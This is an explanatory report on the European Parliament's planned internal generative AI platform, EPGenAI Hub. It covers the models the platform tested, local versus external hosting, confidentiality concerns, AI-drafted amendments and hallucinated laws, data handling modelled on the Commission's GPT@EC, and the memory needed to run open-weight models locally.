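# The European Parliament's internal AI platform, EPGenAI Hub

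## What is EPGenAI Hub, and has it been launched?

EPGenAI Hub is an internal platform that the European Parliament is building to give its elected members (MEPs) and staff access to several generative AI models through one official service. The staff include MEPs' assistants and the officials of Parliament's administration. These models write text, such as a summary, a translation or a draft speech, in response to a user's typed instruction, which can include a pasted document.

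The version Parliament was testing in July 2026 offered five models. Three ran inside Parliament's own systems, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. These were Llama, from the American company Meta; GPT-OSS, from the American company OpenAI; and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. The other two, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the American company Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, were more powerful and ran on computers outside Parliament. Users would pick a model based on how sensitive their task was.

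The platform has probably not launched. The July reports expected a rollout "as early as September", but reports of 5 and 6 November still describe a platform in development, and no later report of a launch had turned up by early December 2026. Parliament decided to build it because MEPs and their assistants were already putting parliamentary drafts into public chatbots, and it wanted to offer them a safer alternative.

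### Who would use it, and for what

Parliament has 720 MEPs. It decides most EU laws jointly with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposals, which Parliament and the Council can change, adopt or reject. MEPs also put written questions to the Commission, give speeches and vote on resolutions, which state Parliament's position without making law.

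Each MEP employs parliamentary assistants, who follow the files, meet interest groups and often write the first draft of what the MEP will sign. Committees of MEPs, each specialising in a field such as agriculture or civil liberties, do the detailed work on laws. Parliament also has a politically neutral administration under a Secretary-General, at present Alessandro Chiocchetti. It includes translators, lawyers, the committees' secretariats, a research service called the EPRS, and DG ITEC, the department that runs Parliament's information technology and cybersecurity. *AI and Parliaments*, an EPRS slide deck about the research service, lists its tasks as supporting individual Members, helping committees with their scrutiny and publishing as a think tank. The Bureau, made up of Parliament's President, Vice-Presidents and Quaestors (MEPs who look after members' practical affairs), sits above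 the administration and decides administrative matters.

Most of the worry about AI in Parliament concerns amendments, which are proposed changes to the text of a draft law or resolution. When a Commission proposal arrives, Parliament refers it to a committee, which names one MEP as rapporteur to steer the file and write the committee's draft report. Other MEPs can then table their own amendments until a deadline. MEPs' assistants write the first drafts of many of these in a two-column document, with the Commission's wording on the left and the MEP's on the right, sometimes with a short justification underneath. Translators put the amendments into the languages the committee needs.

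A large file can attract thousands of amendments. The rapporteur and the MEPs who follow the file for the other political groups merge what they can into compromise amendments, usually in private, and the committee votes. The text then goes to the plenary, the sitting of all MEPs, where a committee, a political group or enough individual members can propose further changes before the vote. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the same text before it becomes law, and their negotiators often settle it before the plenary's final vote.

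An amendment is public once an MEP has tabled it, but the earlier drafts, notes on what a political group would accept and unfinished compromises are not. An MEP's assistant who is short of time might want a model's help with any of these, so it matters where the model runs.

### Language models, open weights and hosting

A language model is an AI system, trained on a very large body of text, that produces an answer to a prompt, which is everything the user types or pastes in. It builds the answer from fragments of words, known as tokens. At each step, the model computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

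The next word after "Having regard to the opinion of the European Economic and Social" is almost certainly "Committee", because the phrase appears near the top of many EU laws. But many numbers are about equally plausible after "Regulation (EU) 2019/", and a model with no document to check against may produce one of them. If no regulation has that number, the result is a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact.

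Training stores what a model has learned in its parameters, also known as weights, which are billions of numbers. A company can keep these numbers to itself, as OpenAI does for the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does for Claude. Or it can publish them. Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small are open-weight models, so anyone with strong enough computers can download the parameters and run the model there, subject to the terms of the licence. (Some reports call them open-source models. The terms overlap, but a company can publish a model's weights and still say little about the text it used for training.)

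A local model runs inside Parliament's own infrastructure. An external model runs on the computers of its supplier or a cloud company, so Parliament has to send prompts there. GPT@EC, the Commission's pilot of a similar tool for its own staff, also supported models "hosted either on-premises or by public cloud providers", according to a data-processing record on the European Ombudsman's website.

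Parliament could run an open-weight model such as Llama on its own machines or rent access to it from a cloud company. If it rented access, prompts would leave Parliament's systems, as they do with ChatGPT. Parliament could run Claude or ChatGPT on its own machines only if the supplier agreed.

| Model in the July 2026 test | Supplier | Weights | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | Open | Parliament's own systems |
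| GPT-OSS | OpenAI (United States) | Open | Parliament's own systems |
| Mistral Small | Mistral (France) | Open | Parliament's own systems |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI (United States) | Closed | Outside |
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic (United States) | Closed | Outside |

The names in this list do not identify specific models. ChatGPT is a chat application that has run on many different OpenAI models over the years. Llama, Mistral Small and Claude Sonnet are lines of models that their suppliers update from time to time, and GPT-OSS comes in two sizes. Neither The Next Web nor TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*, which names the same five, gives a version number for any of them. Versions in the same line can differ considerably in ability, so one can tell little from the list about how good the platform's answers would be.

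Parliament also has its own model, or at least an adapted one, called EuroLLM-22B-EU-legislative. Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Center of Competence has published it on the European Parliament's page at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model is not among the five in the July reports, and there is no public sign that Parliament intends it for the platform, although its name suggests it would suit legislative work on Parliament's own machines.

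### From the July tests to November

The platform existed by July 2026, and Parliament had held workshops to present it to staff. One came with the promise that they would "work smarter and faster", The Next Web reported on 20 July. TechRadar adds that MEPs had also received demonstrations. On 21 July, *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, called the software a beta version, which usually means that outsiders can try it but it is not yet ready for general use.

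The same reports gave the September date. "As early as September" refers to the earliest likely start of a rollout, not a commitment to give everyone access by then.

Unlike the other accounts, *The European Parliament is launching its own AI platform*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, states that Parliament "has launched its own platform", though its headline says "is launching". The detailed July accounts all describe testing, so the article most likely used loose wording for a platform that Parliament had begun to demonstrate.

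The next dated evidence follows a 4 November event in Parliament about AI in legislative work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, wrote on 5 November that Parliament "is building" the platform. Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA* described an internal tool still in development the same day. Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, used much the same words on 6 November.

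These three reports are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because Stanciuc and Kitson both rely on Politico for their accounts of the event. Neither quotes an official on the state of the platform. A journalist adding background in November could have repeated "is building" from July without checking it, so some offices may have got access in the autumn without anyone outside noticing. Still, a general rollout to MEPs and thousands of staff would be hard to miss, particularly in a week when Parliament's President and Secretary-General were both speaking publicly about AI in its work. The platform had probably not launched by early November, and Kitson gives no new date.

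### Are the external models part of the platform?

The reports disagree about what EPGenAI Hub is as well as about timing. In the July account, it is a single entrance to both local and externally hosted models. TechRadar writes that it runs on Parliament's infrastructure and on external hosting. Monitor says that the beta version contains the three open models and reaches ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through external calls, in which the platform's software sends the prompt to the supplier's service and returns the answer. Stegmüller's *EPGenAI Hub*, an article for the German site Hardwareluxx, also describes a central access point to local and externally hosted models.

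The November version describes a narrower platform. Stanciuc writes that it runs on Parliament's own systems and is for sensitive work. For less sensitive work, users keep their access to commercial products, among which Stanciuc includes ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Kitson makes the same distinction. On this account, the platform is entirely local and separate from the commercial tools. Llama, previously listed among the models that Parliament runs itself, is now listed among the tools it keeps away from sensitive material.

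An entirely local platform would prevent an assistant who pastes in a confidential compromise text from sending it to an outside company by picking the wrong model. If the platform offers both local and external models, confidentiality depends largely on how clearly it separates the two and on whether users choose correctly.

The July version is better supported because it names five models and says where each runs. Its division also fits the technology, since the three local models are exactly the three whose weights Parliament could download. The number of outlets adds little support, because they too seem to rely largely on one Politico article. Stronger evidence is that Le Monde Informatique attributes its point about the commercial models to Politico's July reporting, so the November sentence looks like a shortened retelling of the older story. The shortening could have turned "users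 can choose ChatGPT for less sensitive tasks" into "ChatGPT will remain available for less sensitive tasks", with Llama mistakenly grouped with the commercial models because it is a well-known American product.

The main alternative explanation is that Parliament actually changed its plan. Its press service said in July that the choice of models was under review, and Parliament could have decided since then to exclude the external models or to rent Llama from a cloud company. But dropping the platform's two strongest models would have been news, and neither Stanciuc nor Kitson presents it that way. Until Parliament publishes its own description, it makes sense to rely on the July account.

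### Cost, users and the final list of models

The two fullest press accounts, in The Next Web and TechRadar, do not give the platform's cost, the number of testers or the terms of the contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic. Both report that about 2,100 people, roughly 20% of Parliament's staff, use AI tools of any kind in their daily work, but how many of them have tried EPGenAI Hub is unknown.

Official documents may contain details that the press has not reported. Parliament answered a questionnaire on AI tools from COSAC (2026), which brings together the European affairs committees of the EU's national parliaments and a delegation from the European Parliament. Replies were due by 9 February, five months before the platform made the news, and the full answers are in an annex to COSAC's report. Twelve of the parliaments and chambers that replied had built at least one AI tool in-house, so it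 is no longer unusual for a parliament to have its own system.

No revised list of models has appeared since the July review. On 12 November, MEPs adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that it calls for prioritising European AI tools, particularly inside those institutions. The resolution does not bind the administration. But four of the five models tested in July came from American companies, so if the administration follows the resolution, the platform may offer different models when it opens.

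## Why did Parliament decide to build its own platform?

The main reason given in Parliament's own documents is confidentiality. MEPs wanted AI tools that would keep parliamentary material away from outside companies, and the IT department had found that it could not tell how much data the AI features on official devices were sending out. Press coverage in July 2026 gave more weight to complaints about AI-written amendments, which help explain why the platform became news, but Parliament was already working on it by April.

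### Early tools and the framework of March 2024

Parliament had its own AI tools before it had a framework for governing them. Pierluigi Casale, a Parliament innovation officer for data science and AI, described one that summarized documents uploaded by staff in a spring 2024 interview with Verdict, a business and technology site. He had been on leave from Parliament for about a year by then, so the work dates from roughly 2023 or earlier. A head of unit had told Casale's team that staff who received a document in the evening would not have read it by the next morning, but that with the tool they would at least know the gist.

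That service ran partly in the cloud and partly on Parliament's own machines, much like the platform Parliament was testing in 2026. There is no public evidence that the platform grew out of the service, and Casale was speaking personally. But the interview shows that Parliament's technical staff were already comfortable with a mixed arrangement three years before EPGenAI Hub was reported in the news.

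On 11 March 2024, the Bureau limited AI's role to "empowering Members in fulfilling their mandates" and helping the administration improve its services, according to minutes quoted in *AI generative software* (Nielsen, 2024), a published request for access to Parliament's documents. (The request gives the year as 2023, but Parliament's reply to another request by Nielsen gives 2024, which fits the Secretary-General's note on the subject, dated 5 March 2024.) The quoted wording leaves open whether "empowering Members" includes drafting their amendments. Nielsen asked Parliament about that in 2024, and committee chairs were arguing about it two years later.

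The framework that came out of this has three bodies, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), a resolution of April 2026:

- The AI Governance Board oversees Parliament's AI strategy and roadmap, and is responsible for legal compliance and ethical oversight.
- The Inter-DG Steering Group on AI brings together the administration's departments, known as directorates-general or DGs. It drafts the strategies and develops the capabilities they call for.
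- The AI Centre of Competence, inside DG ITEC, guides, promotes and monitors individual AI projects.

DG ITEC would naturally be responsible for a shared language model platform. Neither the resolution nor the correspondence with Nielsen gives the date Parliament approved one or names the body that approved it.

The Bureau's minutes also mentioned a roadmap with planned capabilities, initiatives and timelines. When Nielsen asked for a copy in June 2024, three months after the Bureau's meeting, Parliament answered that it did not hold one at the time. In April 2026, MEPs were still stressing the "urgent need" for a comprehensive AI strategy and a roadmap. The administration may have had unpublished working plans, but Parliament seems to have been building its central AI tool before formally adopting the strategy the tool was meant to serve.

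In the meantime, staff could use public chatbots for work, within guidelines that the Secretary-General approved on 16 April 2024. The guidelines did not cover MEPs.

### The switch-off of February 2026

In February 2026 Parliament's IT department turned off built-in AI features, such as buttons that summarise an email or draft a document, on official laptops, tablets and other devices. The department could not guarantee where the data might end up, according to Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*, which relays Politico's account of an internal email. Some features were sending text to cloud services for tasks the device could have handled itself.

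The support desk told staff that "the full extent of data shared with service providers" was still under assessment, and that it was safer to keep the features off until the assessment was finished. Neither Computing nor TechRadar's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices* reports that anyone had found a leak.

Email, calendars and office applications kept working. Parliament did not name the features or products it had switched off. Officials said the measure was temporary and would last until the department had finished its assessment.

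The measure was probably narrower than TechRadar's headline suggests. The email it quotes is about built-in features, and two months later MEPs noted in the discharge resolution that staff could still use publicly available generative AI tools if they followed the 2024 guidelines. Under the published rules, an assistant who lost the summary button in the mail program could therefore open ChatGPT in a browser and paste in a document that was not sensitive. The rules forbade doing this with sensitive documents, but switching off the built-in features did nothing to prevent it.

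The department had even less control over personal devices. The support desk could only ask people to "consider applying similar precautions" on them, by not giving AI tools broad access to their data and not sharing sensitive information with chatbots.

No source says that the switch-off led to EPGenAI Hub, and the timing suggests otherwise, since MEPs were describing the platform as work in progress by the end of April. But the switch-off shows what Parliament could gain from its own platform. With a local model, DG ITEC's engineers can find out where a prompt goes because they run the machines. With an external model, they can at least know which company receives the prompt and write the software that sends it. They had neither kind of oversight over a feature that a supplier had added to an office program.

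### What MEPs asked for in April 2026

Every year, in a procedure called discharge, Parliament judges how the EU's institutions, including its own administration, spent their budgets. The resolution that MEPs adopted on 29 April 2026 covers the 2024 budget and passed by 431 votes to 131, with 81 abstentions, according to a Parliament summary. Demands in a discharge resolution carry more weight than those in an ordinary one because the EU's Financial Regulation requires institutions to take appropriate steps to act on them and to report back if Parliament asks, although institutions have considerable freedom in how they do so.

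The central demand is in paragraph 35. MEPs note AI's potential for providing accurate information, but say they are worried by the dominance of AI tools from non-EU companies and by the risks to data protection and confidentiality. They ask the administration for "a suite of AI tools" for both MEPs and staff, adapted to each group's needs. The suite should guarantee the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data "by using on-premise infrastructure to prevent data leaks", and should not disclose information to third parties. On-premise means running on Parliament's own computers, as the local models do.

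MEPs put this paragraph straight after several paragraphs on foreign interference, including allegations that member states had spied on Parliament. They evidently saw AI as a way for information to leak. In the same paragraph, they also called on Parliament to publish detailed information on the algorithms and impact assessments of AI systems used in its decisions and procedures, a demand that has received much less attention. If the administration took this demand literally, it would have to publish much more about the platform than it has so far.

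Paragraphs 124 to 128 come much later, under a heading on digitalisation, cybersecurity and AI. MEPs call for continued work on cybersecurity and AI, recall the framework of March 2024, and ask for the missing strategy, with a roadmap and an action plan. In paragraph 126 they note that "work is progressing on Parliament's internal platform dedicated to generative AI". They almost certainly mean EPGenAI Hub, though they do not name it. They also "reiterate" that the platform is a key element for using AI securely and lawfully, particularly in support of MEPs, which suggests that they had said so before this resolution.

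In paragraph 127, MEPs ask that AI projects follow the governance rules and give access that protects sensitive data while allowing the use of publicly available information. In the last of the five, they ask for searchable, AI-assisted transcripts of all committee debates. That would be a fairly safe use for a language model, since the debates are mostly public and anyone can check a transcript against the recording.

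### Do the external models fit that demand?

On a plain reading of paragraph 35, only the three local models meet MEPs' request for on-premise infrastructure. MEPs wanted to stop prompts from leaving Parliament's systems, but every prompt to ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet would leave through the external calls that Monitor described.

One defence of the external models is legal. EU data protection law does not count a company as a "third party" if it handles personal data only on a customer's behalf and under its instructions, so a suitable contract with OpenAI or Anthropic might satisfy the wording about third parties. But it would not satisfy the wording about on-premise infrastructure, and MEPs who had just complained about foreign companies probably did not mean "third parties" in that technical sense.

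The better defence is that paragraphs 35 and 127, read together, could describe a platform with local models for confidential work and external ones for public documents. Paragraph 35 ends by referring to Parliament's current AI policies, which already let staff use public tools for non-sensitive material, and in paragraph 127 MEPs expressly want access that allows the use of public information. An assistant who asks Claude to summarise a published Commission proposal reveals nothing sensitive, except perhaps that the MEP's office is interested in it.

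This is probably close to what the administration had in mind, but MEPs asked for a suite that does not disclose information, and a mixed platform meets that request only as long as users pick the right model. The administration could reduce the risk of disclosure by making a local model the default, or by blocking external models for certain kinds of document. The July reports mention no such safeguard.

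### How many people use AI in Parliament?

Nearly all the coverage reports that about 2,100 people, or roughly 20% of staff, use AI. The Next Web's *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (2026) says they use it every day. TechRadar says they use AI tools "in their daily work", which does not necessarily mean every day. PCW Plus' *Saját AI-platformot kap az Európai Parlament*, a Hungarian article, refers to daily use of "some AI tool" and attributes the number only to reports. The figure in all three most likely comes from Politico's article, so they amount to one source. None of them explains who counted the users or how.

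If DG ITEC counted connections from Parliament's network, the figure leaves out anyone using a chatbot on a personal phone. If it comes from a survey, it depends on who answered and whether they admitted to using tools their managers might dislike. "AI tool" could also include machine translation, whose use would be unsurprising in an institution with many translators.

If 2,100 people are 20% of staff, the total is about 10,500, but the reports do not specify whether that includes MEPs' assistants or political group employees. Assistants are the most likely to be working on confidential draft amendments, so a figure for them alone would be far more useful.

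The number is good evidence that many people in Parliament had taken up AI before there was an official platform, but I would not use it to support much more than that. It gives no indication of how many had pasted a confidential text into a public chatbot, which is the problem the platform is supposed to solve.

### The committee chairs' complaints

At a meeting in July 2026, several committee chairs complained that MEPs and their assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments and other legislative work. According to The Next Web, the signs were a surge in amendments needing translation, recognisable drafting styles and occasional references to laws that do not exist.

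The invented law is the strongest of these signs, because it is the hardest to explain without AI. A tired assistant can mistype a regulation's number, but is unlikely to make up a plausible regulation. The evidence from the surge in amendments is weaker, since the report gives no numbers for it and the volume varies anyway with the size and contentiousness of the files. Recognisable styles are also weak evidence, because offices can copy wording from interest groups and from one another.

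Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP from the liberal Renew group, said that some colleagues were clearly using AI for questions, speeches and amendments. Brando Benifei, an MEP who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that Parliament had "not been immune to AI slop", meaning low-quality text generated in bulk.

The complaints continued over the summer. At the 4 November event on AI in legislative work, Secretary-General Chiocchetti described an MEP who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. Stanciuc reports that Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove the advice wrong, and Le Monde Informatique identifies the tool as ChatGPT. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates why the chairs were worried about volume. A chatbot can produce a legal argument in under a minute, which someone then has to check.

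A week later, heise online's *AI floods EU institutions with requests and hallucinations* (2026) attributed a flood of amendments and questions to chatbots. More questions are unlikely to speed up the Commission's replies, which were already slow. In the discharge resolution, MEPs complained that in 2024 the Commission had answered only a limited proportion of their written questions on time, and that the slowest reply took 475 days.

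TechRadar writes that MEPs' concerns about the growing use of AI prompted Parliament to develop the platform. Concerns raised at the July meeting cannot have prompted it, because work was under way by April, but MEPs may well have raised similar concerns earlier.

The platform doesn't address the chairs' complaints well. Llama can generate a nonexistent regulation as easily as ChatGPT can, even when it runs on Parliament's own servers. An official tool could also increase the number of amendments by bringing AI to people who had avoided it. The chairs asked the Secretary-General for guidelines, which suit the problem better.

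### What the budget documents reveal about cost and timing

Before the discharge vote, MEPs sent the administration 55 written questions, and the Committee on Budgetary Control discussed the replies in public on 8 December 2025, with the Secretary-General present. The replies may include early estimates of the platform's cost or launch date, but MEPs put neither in the discharge resolution.

The resolution does give the total for DG ITEC, which had a final budget of €179.4 million in 2024, or 7.5% of Parliament's spending, and 579 staff at the end of that year. That budget covers everything from videoconferencing to printing, so it is only a very loose upper limit on what Parliament could have spent on the platform in 2024. Most of the spending on the platform may have come later.

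Some of the infrastructure is older. DG ITEC awarded a contract for a Tier IV data centre in 2022 and set it up in 2023. Tier IV is the highest industry standard, for centres designed to keep running when a component fails. The rating does not show whether the centre has the specialised processors that language models need, which would be a large part of the cost of running models locally.

The contracts may eventually give a better idea. Parliament has to publish those worth more than €15,000, so a direct agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company should appear in its annual list. An order through a Commission contract would be harder to trace, and Parliament's press service said in July that models were becoming available through cloud providers the Commission had recently contracted. If Parliament keeps to the same calendar, MEPs will question the administration about the 2025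 budget around the end of 2026 and vote in spring 2027.

### Would an approved tool work better than a ban?

PCW Plus describes the platform's aim as keeping sensitive documents out of uncontrolled public chatbots, rather than stopping people from using AI. The case for the platform assumes that people will leave public chatbots if they have a good official tool, but will quietly keep using them if they face only a ban.

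A ban does not reduce anyone's workload, and even Andrews, who regards writing questions, speeches and amendments as a core duty of an elected member, said he understood why busy colleagues used AI. A ban would also be hard to enforce. DG ITEC can block a website on an official laptop but not on a private phone, and the existing staff rules do not bind MEPs. Computing cites unnamed studies that found employees often paste internal documents into AI tools, sometimes in breach of company policy.

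As far as the public record shows, Parliament has never tried a general ban on public chatbots, so it has no such ban to compare the platform with. The problem in July does not show that a ban had failed, because in February Parliament had only switched off built-in features. The July concern was about chatbots, which staff were still allowed to use for work that was not sensitive.

A case at the Commission suggests that having an official AI tool does not stop all use of public ones, which is a reason for Parliament to be cautious. In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman that a Commission reply to a request for documents contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. If the complaint is right, ChatGPT was used even though the Commission has its own tool, the GPT@EC pilot. But the case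 rests on a single link, and the official who wrote the reply may not have had access to the pilot.

I suspect the claim is true if the official tool is good enough, but that condition conflicts with paragraph 35's demand for on-premise infrastructure, because the strongest models in the July test were external. If the administration removed them, nothing typed into the platform would leave Parliament, but a parliamentary assistant who found the local models slow or clumsy might go back to using ChatGPT in a browser, where Parliament has no control. If it kept them, fewer people would have a reason to leave the platform, but some text would go to American companies by an approved route, occasionally including text that should have stayed inside Parliament.

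Whether a local-only platform would leak less than one with all five models depends on how many people would put up with it, and Parliament has published nothing on that. DG ITEC could find out by offering some offices only the local models and others all five, then comparing how much traffic each group still sends to public chatbots from official devices. This would miss chatbot use on private phones, so DG ITEC would need to ask people about that.

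With its own platform, Parliament can also restrict the use of public AI tools while still giving staff an AI tool to use. Chiocchetti's principles for the new guidelines, set out in November, include a rule that nobody should put sensitive files into a public tool. That is much easier to ask of a parliamentary assistant with a deadline in an hour if there is an internal tool for those files.

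## How does a platform with local and external models work?

A sensitive file given to an internal tool stays inside Parliament only if the model that processes it also runs there. Most steps are the same for local and external models, but where the software sends the prompt depends on which model the user picks.

Parliament has not published a technical description of EPGenAI Hub. The July reports establish little beyond the five models, where each one runs, and that users choose between them. The best guide to the rest is GPT@EC, the Commission's similar tool, because other EU bodies use it and publish how it handles their staff's data. One of them, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its notice about its own use of the tool (EDPS, 2026) lists what GPT@EC records, where it sends prompts and how long it keeps them. EPGenAI Hub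 could differ on any of these points.

### A prompt to a local model

Suppose an MEP wants their assistant to cut a draft amendment from 90 words to 40. The MEP has not yet tabled the amendment, which would make farmers leave an unsprayed strip along rivers.

The assistant starts by logging in. GPT@EC uses EU Login, the Commission's account system, to check the person's username and email address, and a separate system to check their department. No report identifies which login system EPGenAI Hub uses. If it relies on Parliament's own accounts, nothing leaves Parliament at this step. If it relies on EU Login, the Commission receives the login details but not the amendment.

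The assistant then picks Mistral Small because the draft is confidential, pastes in the text and types "Shorten this without changing who has to do what". The press accounts do not mention whether the platform prompts users to state how sensitive a text is or leaves that entirely to their judgement. GPT@EC has a sensitivity setting and never saves chats marked "Sensitive non-classified" in the user's chat history.

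The platform's software then assembles the full prompt. It usually combines the user's message with standing instructions from the administrators, the text of any attached document and the earlier messages in the conversation. It resends those earlier messages every time because a language model does not retain the conversation between answers. If the assistant had attached the draft as a file, the software would extract its text and add all of it or, for a long file, selected passages. All of this can happen on Parliament's own servers.

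The prompt now travels over the internal network to a server with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel. The model generates the shortened amendment there, one token at a time, and the words appear on the assistant's screen as it produces them. No data leaves Parliament, and Mistral does not learn that someone has used its model, because the weights are a file of numbers that works without a connection to the company.

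A local model could still leak information through web search. OpenAI's page for the larger GPT-OSS model, *gpt-oss-120b*, lists web browsing among the model's abilities. If DG ITEC connected a local model to a search engine, the search engine would receive the model's search terms, and a search for existing rules on unsprayed strips would hint at what the MEP was planning. None of the reports mentions web search on EPGenAI Hub.

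Finally, for every exchange, GPT@EC logs the user's identity, email address and IP address, the model, the prompt and the answer. It keeps security and audit logs for one year and token counts for billing for two. According to the EDPS, encryption prevents anyone, including system administrators, from reading the logged chats in plain text. Users can delete their chat history at any time, but the notice does not extend that right to the audit log. The European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025), a record of a pilot at another EU body, instead gives 90 days for users' interactions, so retention periods can differ between installations.

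A local model therefore keeps the draft away from outside companies, but a copy may well remain in a log inside Parliament. Parliament has not published who can open that log, which would matter to a parliamentary assistant working on a text that other political groups must not see.

### The same prompt to an external model

If the assistant picks Claude Sonnet instead, the login and the assembly of the prompt do not change. The platform's software then sends the whole prompt, including the draft amendment, the assistant's instruction and any attached passages, outside Parliament's systems to a computer belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company. Encryption protects the prompt as it travels over the internet, but the receiving computer has to decrypt it because the model needs the actual text to compute an answer.

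The assistant's name does not have to be sent with the prompt. Software of this kind usually sends prompts under the institution's account, so the supplier can tell that a prompt came from Parliament but not from which office. However, a draft included in the prompt often has the MEP's name at the top, which identifies the office.

The answer comes back the same way, and the platform logs the exchange as before. What stays behind at the other end depends on the contract and the settings. GPT@EC's cloud suppliers process prompts only in memory and store nothing, according to the EDPS, and their contracts bar them from viewing prompts or answers. Parliament may have similar terms for EPGenAI Hub, but it has not published them. It could not easily check compliance from the outside either. (What the law requires before an institution sends such data out is a separate matter.)

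A user could easily expose confidential text by accident when switching from a local to an external model in the middle of a conversation. Suppose the assistant shortens the confidential amendment with Mistral Small, dislikes the style, and selects Claude Sonnet to ask for "something more elegant". If the platform carries the conversation over, it also sends Claude the earlier messages, including the full draft. The assistant may not notice, because the new message contains nothing confidential. DG ITEC could prevent this by starting an empty conversation whenever a user switches from a local to an external model, but it is not known whether it has done so.

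The vocabulary can also mislead people. The European Ombudsman's record restricts staff to "in-house LLMs" (large language models), but the only model it lists is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which runs in Microsoft's cloud. "In-house" here presumably means that staff reach the models through the Commission's tool. A parliamentary assistant could similarly assume that everything on EPGenAI Hub is internal because it is an official internal platform.

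Political groups may already store some drafts outside DG ITEC's control. In its discharge resolution of April 2026, the European Parliament noted that the groups have "substantial autonomy over their IT services" and use them to store information about their activities. If a group keeps a compromise text with an outside provider, using a local model on the platform does not keep that text in-house.

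### How external access differs from a consumer chatbot

An institution can reach an external model through the developer's programming interface (API), which lets the institution's software send prompts to the model and receive answers, or through a cloud company that resells access. GPT@EC uses Microsoft's Azure cloud for OpenAI's models, Mistral's own infrastructure for some Mistral models, and Amazon's cloud as well.

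Parliament already uses a reseller for Archibot, a public chatbot that its Archives Unit built on Claude. Archibot reaches the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*. EPGenAI Hub may reach Claude Sonnet the same way, but no source confirms it. When Parliament uses a reseller, the cloud company is usually the main company it has to trust with its prompts.

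Monitor's account of external calls suggests that "ChatGPT" on the platform means an OpenAI model accessed through an API, not the consumer application. The distinction matters for the assistant's amendment.

Companies often train their models on conversations from free accounts unless the user objects, whereas business contracts normally exclude this. According to an unsigned comparison by KI-Wissensraum (2026), training on inputs is on by default for free Claude accounts and off for business ones, though such defaults "change monthly". Prompts and answers on GPT@EC are not used to train models.

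A consumer chatbot also saves conversations in the user's account, on the supplier's computers, and the supplier may have to keep them even if the user wants them deleted. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in a copyright case. According to the software vendor Cyberwerksuite, OpenAI stated that the order did not cover its Enterprise product or API customers whose contracts provide for zero data retention. Cyberwerksuite has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction is a common one. A parliamentary assistant using a personal ChatGPT account at that time would not have been exempt.

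A consumer chatbot comes with the supplier's monitoring for abuse, which may involve storing conversations and letting employees review some of them. The Commission had the cloud providers' monitoring switched off on GPT@EC so that they would have no reason to keep prompts. Instead, it runs a scanner on its own servers that checks every prompt and answer for abusive or harmful content. Parliament would need something similar for its local models in any case, because a downloaded model keeps the behaviour it learned in training and no supplier monitors its use.

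An API also provides fewer features than a chatbot application. Web search, saved files and the instructions that shape a chatbot's tone are often part of the application, so DG ITEC has to build or buy its own versions. Someone used to ChatGPT may find the same model worse on EPGenAI Hub for this reason alone.

### How Parliament can run a model itself

To run an open-weight model, engineers download the files with its parameters, load them into the memory of one or more GPUs, and start a program that receives prompts from the platform at an internal network address. vLLM, a widely used program for this, can start Mistral Small 4 with a single command. It can also process prompts from many users together, which matters when hundreds of parliamentary assistants use the platform at once before a voting deadline.

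Memory is usually the main constraint. The processor needs quick access to all the parameters, and the space they take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often publish parameters at 16 bits each. Storing them with fewer bits, known as quantisation, saves memory but loses some precision, much as rounding does.

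The memory needed for Mistral Small's weights depends heavily on the version. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives the newest version with a published size 119 billion parameters, which is probably too many for it to count as a small model. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the format in which Mistral supplies the weights, it needs 119 gigabytes (GB). At 16 bits it would need 238 GB. NVIDIA's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* also lists a 4-bit version, which would need about 60 GB. The older Mistral Small 3 models had only 24 billion parameters, so one of them would fit into 48 GB even at 16 bits.

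The calculation for GPT-OSS takes one more step because OpenAI stored the parameters at two different precisions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* lists 116.83 billion parameters for the larger model. About 114.7 billion take 4.25 bits each, which makes 60.9 GB. The remaining 2.1 billion or so take 16 bits each and add 4.2 GB, for a total of about 65 GB. OpenAI lists the file size as 60.8 GiB, which is also about 65 GB because a GiB is slightly larger than a GB. The same calculation gives just under 14 GB for the smaller model.

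| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, smaller | 20.91 billion | mostly 4.25 | 14 GB |
| GPT-OSS, larger | 116.83 billion | mostly 4.25 | 65 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 4 | 60 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 8 | 119 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 16 | 238 GB |

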